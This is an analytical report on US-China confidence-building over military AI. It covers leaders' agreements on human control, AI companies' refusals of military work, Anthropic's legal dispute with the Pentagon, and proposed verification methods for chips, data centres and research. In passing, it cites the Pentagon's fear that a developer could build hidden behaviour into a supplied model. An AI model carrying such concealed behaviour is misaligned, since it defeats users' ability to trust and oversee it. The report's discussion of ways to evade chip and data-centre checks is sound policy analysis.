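The American fact sheet on Xi's September visit to Washington announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) doesn't define an incident. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She considers them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty without limiting forces.

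Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's public remarks were about keeping AI under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released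 after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi calling for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of armed forces.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nearly the same | None of substance |
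| September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "communication channel for SI incidents" | The countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and "AI must be kept under human control" | Washington lists new arrangements, while Beijing states a principle |
| November 2026 | Spoken: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Written: "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Washington's version is about war, while Beijing's covers all AI |

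Bessent also described the Shenzhen understanding in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a person. If a general ordered an offensive and the drones then chose their own targets, the operation would satisfy the last version because a person launched it, but it would arguably break the first. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

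Bessent may have been reporting a private exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have been applying Xi's general phrase to the battlefield. According to an account published by Geopolitechs, China's delegation at A Coruña had already called for relevant weapon systems to stay under human control, so Xi could have agreed without changing China's position. But Beijing has committed itself to very little, because if a Chinese drone attacked without human approval, Washington would have only Bessent's word that Xi had promised otherwise.

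The leaders were able to put security commitments in writing. On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin signed up to the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which states that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises talks on nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI, perhaps because only two of the three countries were party to the AI agreement.

### Whether anyone changed plans

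Most of Washington's public actions that autumn suggest that it kept competing. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that within a week of Xi's September visit, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

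During the same week, the United States opposed legally binding limits on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in Geneva. Russia and Israel also resisted them. Before the conference, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reported that the conference agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left the accord's legal status open. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

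All of this is consistent with what Bessent described, because a country can build as many autonomous systems as it likes and still have a person order every major operation. Bessent told his interviewer that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America "must stay ahead". On that view, Washington could fully believe Beijing without cancelling any programmes. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility and judgement in American military AI. They would have given Beijing a firmer assurance than an interview, but Congress had not passed them when Frudd wrote.

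Chinese commentators noticed the same separation. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said something close to this himself, so Cui's view needs no special suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators and state media went further, saying the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They took a rival's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, as John Foster Dulles did in the 1950s.

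The chip rules show how one country's precaution can reduce another's trust. If export limits keep Chinese military AI weaker, the United States loses less by believing a false Chinese promise, so it needs less confidence in that promise before it can hold back. But China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rules, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the damage. If Beijing expects the limits to stay whatever it does, it has less reason to offer restraint.

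It is harder to say whether China changed its plans. The procurement study stops at the end of 2024, before any of the 2026 statements, and a new Chinese rule on human approval would probably be secret. The AI talks reveal little about military plans because trade negotiators on both sides have mainly coordinated them, and analysts at Fudan University expected them to lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. Trade officials can set up a channel for incidents, but they don't write an army's rules for using weapons. Trump and Xi both have authority over their armed forces, but neither has published an order putting the Shenzhen understanding into effect.

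Intelligence services may view these assurances differently from how their governments have received them in public. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, American agencies judged that China had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could have that ambition and still sincerely promise to keep people in charge of weapons. The agencies may also have direct evidence of whether a person has to approve an attack, such as intercepted orders or reports from Chinese engineers. Washington would learn far more from such evidence than from speeches, but outsiders might not see it for decades.

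## How have rival powers received AI companies' refusals of military work?

Private companies write much of the software that armed forces want, and since 2018 several have publicly refused some or all military work. A foreign government may believe that a company's refusal is sincere and still expect the company's country to get the technology, either from another supplier or by forcing the company to provide it.

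### Pledges that companies later dropped

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations signed it, including DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. The pledge allowed all other military work, and nobody was responsible for checking that signatories kept it. Many of them had no weapons business to give up, so signing was weak evidence that they would refuse such work.

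Google had made a broader promise the month before. It had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, and thousands of its employees had signed a letter of protest. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

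Google removed the exclusion in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis had personally signed the 2018 pledge, but the change did not break it because it covers only autonomous weapons. Anyone who predicted in 2018 that competition would lead Google to drop its exclusion was right, though that doesn't mean Google was secretly building weapons before then.

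OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped its ban more quietly. Until January 2024 its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but still barred users from harming people or developing weapons. By the end of the year it had announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve defences against drones.

Meta lets people download its Llama models, under terms that at first prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta could not enforce its ban on them because they already had the file. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

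These three companies relaxed their rules within about 13 months of one another. A rival that had relied on any of their promises would have had to change its plans, even if the company had made the promise sincerely.

### Armed robot dogs

In October 2022, six robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review their customers' intended uses "when possible". Two months earlier, an exhibitor at a Russian arms fair had shown a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. Observers soon identified it as a model that anyone could buy online from Unitree, a Chinese company that later signed the pledge.

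In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. The robot closely resembled a Unitree model, but Unitree has denied selling its products to the Chinese armed forces.

Unitree's denial could well be true. Some of its robots cost only a few thousand dollars, and an army can buy them through a dealer and bolt on a weapon. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on what looked like a Unitree robot, and nobody concluded that Unitree was working for the Marine Corps. A picture of an army's armed robot is therefore very little evidence about the manufacturer. Sales records would be better evidence, as would signs that Unitree's engineers had adapted the software to cope with a rifle's recoil.

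In May 2025, members of a US House committee on China asked the administration to investigate Unitree's links with the Chinese armed forces. Boston Dynamics had signed the same letter as Unitree but did not attract similar suspicion in Washington. Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from the footage and from what Americans already believed about the two companies.

### What Anthropic refused

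The best test so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic made a partial pledge, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but was otherwise an eager military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He added that it was vital to use AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

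The contract terms that applied to the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. military also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

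A Chinese official would have found little reassurance in these terms. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and the ban on autonomous warfare covered only one company's model. Anthropic justified the second ban partly by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, a reason that would no longer apply if the model improved. It also cited its values, which might last longer.

Even Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits, because it could not see what military users asked Claude to do. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If a foreign government had asked whether Claude was choosing targets, Anthropic could have sincerely said no and been wrong, much as a Swiss minister could have been about Crypto AG.

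### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

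Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March restricted customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

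Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. In October, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that the company still put its lost business in the billions. But in November it raised 81.3 billion dollars in the largest stock market listing in history, so investors evidently thought it could prosper without the Pentagon.

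Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal, because Amodei published it two days after Hegseth had described the punishment. A company that secretly wanted to supply autonomous weapons is unlikely to have chosen a public fight that got it expelled from classified networks. The refusal may also have pleased some of Anthropic's customers and employees, which would have reduced the sacrifice but not necessarily made the refusal easier for a deceiver to imitate.

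### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under the defence procurement law | Designation under the supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
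| Main reason | Officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build unwanted limits into Claude |
| Position in late November 2026 | Cancelled, with a permanent injunction | In force, while Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it on department work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions"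 but held that its motives did not matter.

On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

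In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin doubted that officials had sincerely feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger, and Michael had kept negotiating. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into models the Pentagon was already running. It still claimed that it could no longer trust the company, but Judge Lin considered this largely a pretext.

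The appeals court took the worry more seriously. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions. The Pentagon can test the security of each new Claude model it gets from its own supplier before using it, yet it still argued that it could not rule out hidden behaviour. A rival government could make that argument with much more force, because it cannot run those tests.

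### What a foreign government could infer

Even a rival that believed Anthropic completely would have learned very little about the American armed forces, because the Pentagon was seeking replacements for Claude. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. By September it was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

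Suppose four companies could each supply the software for an autonomous weapon, and a rival thinks each has a 70 per cent chance of holding to a refusal. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all four hold out is about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Real companies do not decide independently, because they can all see how Anthropic was punished. That punishment made Anthropic's sincerity easier to believe, but it also gave the rival a reason to expect fewer refusals from other companies.

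Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. These are close to the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. A suspicious rival could take the Pentagon's refusal to write those exclusions into a contract as proof that Parnell was lying. But a government that never intended to build such weapons might also object to a supplier setting limits on its armed forces, so the refusal is weak evidence of the Pentagon's intentions.

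OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic harder to interpret. In July OpenAI published principles under which the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those limits, its objection to Anthropic must have gone beyond these two uses. It may have been about who interprets the limits, or about Anthropic's criticism in the press, as Judge Lin concluded. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal as "safety theater". Foreign analysts would need to see both contracts, and how the Pentagon applies them, to judge whether OpenAI had secured limits that Anthropic could not.

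American officials do not agree on what Anthropic refused. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record lists only autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. A foreign reader who relied on Michael's account would think Anthropic had refused far more than it had.

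The rest of the government also sent mixed messages. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together" a day before Michael repeated that the company was a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. A determined sceptic in Beijing could conclude that the two sides had staged the quarrel, although two lawsuits and the loss of the Pentagon's contracts make that seem unlikely.

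### Mockery and fatalism in China

Anthropic was already unpopular in China. It had campaigned in Washington for limits on chip sales, and in September 2025 it had barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. On 23 February 2026, the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale by training their own models on Claude's answers. Days later, the US government threatened Anthropic with a label previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

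ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese and Taiwanese commentary, found that the strongest feeling on Chinese social media was a sense of irony. Several outlets called Anthropic a thief crying thief, because it had trained its own models on material from the internet without permission. The technology site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic had timed its accusations to help its negotiations with the Pentagon. On that view, Anthropic was seeking the American government's favour even while refusing its terms.

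Other commentators concluded that the state always prevails. The business site TMTPost wrote that there had never been a "neutral zone" in the development of advanced AI and that idealists like Anthropic would be crushed by state power. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several writers argued that a company may choose whether to join a defence programme but cannot dictate how an army uses the technology. Some pointed out that in February Anthropic had also dropped a promise to pause training new models if they reached certain danger thresholds.

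That change is poor evidence for their claim, since the promise was about safety in training, not military use. It does support the weaker claim that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, will revise a public commitment when circumstances change. The dispute supports only half of the fatalists' argument. The American government found other suppliers, so it did not need Anthropic's consent. But nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had still not given in, and Michael was still complaining about the refusal.

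A minority of Chinese writers took Anthropic at its word. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist news site Guancha, argued that what Amodei really feared was powerful AI without constraints, whoever had it. The column acknowledged that Anthropic had joined in America's competition with China, but concluded that it "draws red lines in both directions". This reading explains more of the company's behaviour than the mockery does, because a firm that cared only about pleasing Washington would have signed the contract. Beijing may still have reason to fear Anthropic, which refused two uses of its model while helping the American armed forces with many others.

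Chinese officials criticised both the Pentagon and Anthropic. The defence ministry attacked the Pentagon's demands in March, and the foreign ministry rebuked Amodei in September for urging the United States to curb Chinese AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. A government could make both complaints whether or not it believed Anthropic's refusal was genuine.

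Press commentary is weak evidence of what any government believes. Chinese outlets are censored, and the Atlantic Council warns that their coverage showed how the political system wanted to present the affair at home. Beijing had an interest in making American technology policy look chaotic and American military AI look dangerous. Social media posts are even weaker evidence of what the people who assess foreign armed forces think. The commentary does show which arguments were circulating, including several that an official could use to dismiss a foreign company's pledge.

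### DeepMind seen from the Chinese military

Xiao (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote, examined how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of their government's.

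DeepMind was an unlikely company to see this way. It was based in London, AlphaGo played a board game, and its founders had reportedly sold the company to Google on the condition that nobody use its technology for military purposes. The Chinese researchers may not have known about that condition, or may have thought it would not hold in a crisis. Their reasoning resembles the doubt about an ally that sincerely abstains but might later have to join in.

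Google's later conduct has made their view look more reasonable. After leaving Project Maven, it bid for other Pentagon work and dropped its ban on weapons work, and by 2026 it was supplying one of the models the Pentagon was testing to replace Claude. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also showed that an American government was willing to consider compelling a company. Still, Xiao's finding is about how these researchers saw DeepMind's abilities, so it cannot show how they would react to a company's refusal of military work. Researchers who want money for military AI also have a reason to describe foreign breakthroughs as threats.

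Patell and Guest conclude from Xiao's work that adversaries might wrongly believe American AI companies have close links with their government, even if the real links are few. A company that wants a foreign power to believe its refusal would therefore have to provide evidence of its independence as well as its intentions. Anthropic provided some evidence of independence by suing the government, though a Chinese reader could easily take its defeat in the appeals court as proof that it is not independent.

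### The Taiwanese objection

Some Taiwanese analysts worried that China would take advantage of a sincere American refusal. In comments that ChinaTalk translated, Pei-Shiue Hsieh of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank, argued that dictatorships have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI. Hsieh reasoned that their leaders can ignore the ethical campaigns that can influence politicians and companies in a democracy.

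Hsieh compared the refusals to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which restrained the United States while China refused to join and built up its own missiles. In Hsieh's scenario, Anthropic's resistance succeeds, the rest of Silicon Valley follows, and American military AI falls far behind, giving China an overwhelming lead in autonomous weapons. If Hsieh is right that Beijing would keep arming while the United States held back, better proof of American restraint would make matters worse. Better proof might also have made matters worse with the Soviet leaders, who expanded their biological weapons programme after Nixon gave up the American one.

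The scenario depends on refusals spreading widely enough to leave the Pentagon without a good supplier. This was conceivable, since more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But by the summer, Google's and OpenAI's models were among the candidates to replace Claude. Hsieh may also exaggerate how free authoritarian leaders are, because they too have reason to fear weapons that their commanders cannot control. In February 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an article by the academic Zhu Qichao on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. ChinaTalk takes the article as a sign that Beijing had not settled the question.

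Other Taiwanese writers had the opposite concern. One, who publishes as Future Lin, asked who would dare to refuse the military once governments could designate technology companies as threats to national security. Many Taiwanese AI start-ups hope for American government contracts, and they now have to consider how much business they might lose by setting an ethical limit. If most decide the loss would be too great, companies will make fewer pledges, though rivals might have better reason to believe those that remain.

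### How Americans judge Chinese companies

American officials and legislators make much the same argument about Chinese companies as Chinese commentators made about Anthropic. They often begin with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A company that has to help when the state asks can truthfully deny having military ties and still acquire them soon afterwards.

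When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, it argued that the law could compel them to cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their leaders wanted. A few months later, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate too, and Chinese analysts asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could demand access to it.

Americans have more reason to doubt that a Chinese AI company could refuse military work than Chinese readers have to doubt that an American one could. Anthropic refused in public, sued its government, won one of its two cases and went on selling Claude to almost everyone else. Outsiders know of no large Chinese AI company that has done anything similar. A commenter on a Taiwanese message board asked whether Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, would dare to tell the Chinese army which tasks it could use his models for.

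But the law applies to every company in China, so an American analyst needs evidence about a particular company to tell whether it is working for the armed forces. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify the records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

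Even if the figure is accurate, the records would show only that the armed forces wanted to use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military laboratory can run them without the company's help or knowledge. Showing that the company was taking part would require evidence that its staff had adapted a model for the armed forces.

Other Chinese companies have denied similar accusations. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing developer Zhipu on its trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese armed forces. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memorandum that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese armed forces to target the United States. Alibaba called the claims completely false. Either company would have denied the accusation whether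 or not it was true, since admitting it could mean losing American customers, investors and chips. The denials should therefore hardly change American estimates of whether the companies are helping.

DeepSeek's licence for its early models prohibited any military use, but in January 2025 the company released its best-known model, R1, under a standard open-source licence without that restriction. An American who already distrusted DeepSeek might think the ban had been a cover that the company no longer needed. DeepSeek could equally have wanted a simple licence that developers knew and liked. The old ban would have been no easier to enforce than Meta's, because a military laboratory that had downloaded the model could ignore it.

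## What can raise confidence when full inspection is impossible?

A rival that cannot inspect everything can still check narrower claims, such as how many AI chips a country has or whether a company has sold anything to an army. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, mostly with American chip export controls or a future treaty on the most powerful AI systems in mind, so the methods only partly fit promises about military AI.

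| Measure | Claim it can test | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and auditing data centres | "We have this many chips, and they are here" | Inspectors could start now, and remote location checks are close |
| Hardware that reports or limits use | "These chips did only the work we declared" | Mostly designs and early prototypes |
| Monitoring of research | "Our researchers have stopped this line of work" | Interviews and resident auditors have precedents, but automated code review needs development |
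| Outside audits of contracts | "We do not sell our AI for this use" | Auditors could start now at companies that agree |
| Protected whistleblowers | Any claim that insiders would know to be false | National schemes exist for financial fraud, but a global one is only a proposal |
| Incident notices and hotlines | "That was an accident" | Military hotlines exist, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on an AI channel |

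### Counting chips and finding data centres

The simplest check is to visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with a list. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate such visits as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk cases because they take so much labour.

A cheating party can show inspectors fake machines. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that people in the scheme used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, which later passed an audit by the US Commerce Department (Fortune, 2026). The real servers had allegedly already left for China. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the machines run.

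They could also name a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy. A chip smuggled abroad would probably miss the deadline, though the owner might send a replica with the right number on it.

Another method is to have chips report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Someone could cheat by extracting the key and putting it in another machine near the server, or by taking control of the server. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for one Nvidia chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. A bill that would require location checks on exported American chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

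These methods would let Washington track chips it has exported. They would not let Beijing track chips in the United States, or let Washington track chips made in China, unless both governments agreed to use them at home.

They also cover only the sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes hidden data centres as the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling chips. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can spot. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and none of the smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. Even a site with 10,000 to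 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner is actively hiding it.

This gap is serious for a treaty on the largest AI systems and worse for promises about military AI, because software that recognises a radar in a photograph needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot. A country could train it in the container, or openly in a civilian data centre that had passed every inspection.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

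Chips could also record their computations or block some of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters that count a chip's calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another four years. Software can already infer from power use and network traffic whether a data centre is training AI, with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

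One ambitious design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The second processor records what the chip does and can block work that breaks agreed rules. Each side would worry that the other had built a secret flaw into this processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking itself whenever the processors disagreed. A cheat might still tamper with devices at the factory. If inspectors took apart one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad devices, but a thief might need only one bad device to get a powerful model out of the system.

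It may be easier to leave the chips alone and record what enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting equipment on the data centre's outside cables to make a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic. Inspectors keep the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick records at random and have a secure facility rerun the work to see whether it matches. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

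Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A cheat could evade it by using an undeclared data centre or carrying the results out on a disk, so the method also needs guards and a search for hidden sites. The method would show whether the owner had described its work truthfully, but somebody would still have to decide whether that work was military.

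Aarne and Petrie also consider putting such a processor inside a weapon, which comes closest to testing a promise of human control. A drone might fire only after receiving a coded approval from an operator. They call the idea speculative. The owner could replace the processor with an unrestricted one when war broke out, and a rival would have trouble checking the installation without learning how the rest of the drone worked. A program could also send the approvals without anyone looking at the target. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip in a civilian data centre or a delivery drone could detect military use by itself, because it can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

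### Why most checks measure quantity

Even a complete count of the chips would not show what they were used for. A bomb needs uranium enriched to a much higher level than a power station does, but computations leave no similar physical evidence of their purpose, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

If secret competitors are as likely as abstainers to pass a chip audit, a rival learns nothing from a pass about whether the pledge is sincere. The chip count is still useful for planning, because it gives the rival an upper limit on how large a secret programme could be. A rival that knows the other side has only 5,000 chips can stop preparing for what that side might do with a million.

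To learn what the chips are used for, a rival would have to ask the people who do the work or look at the work itself, which brings back the conflict between openness and military secrecy.

### Monitoring researchers

People are also easier to watch than small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new techniques in two well-known AI models with fewer than eight H100s per technique, far too little equipment to detect from outside. The number of people who can advance the most capable AI systems is probably in the tens of thousands, so inspectors could identify many of them.

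Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 measures for checking a halt to superintelligence research. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only the parts that broke the rules. Inspectors could interview researchers or visit a suspicious site at short notice. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets its members demand such visits, which the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

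These methods help with a military pledge because an auditor who reads a project's plans or talks to its engineers can recognise work on choosing targets. But a government that wanted to cheat would move a few good researchers to a laboratory that the auditors did not know about. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research in future, which would make the list of human experts less useful, because a government can copy an AI researcher onto hidden machines without anyone noticing a missing colleague.

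The proposal covers companies that have promised to stop certain research altogether. A government that has made only a partial pledge still has legitimate military laboratories, and it is unlikely to let a rival station auditors in them.

### Auditing company contracts

A company that promises not to supply weapons could hire a neutral auditor to read its contracts, customer lists and accounts and publish only whether they are consistent with the promise. Brundage suggests using outside auditors in roughly this way, so that companies can back up claims about how customers use their technology without releasing all the evidence. The method needs no new technology, since financial auditors already examine contracts and revenue.

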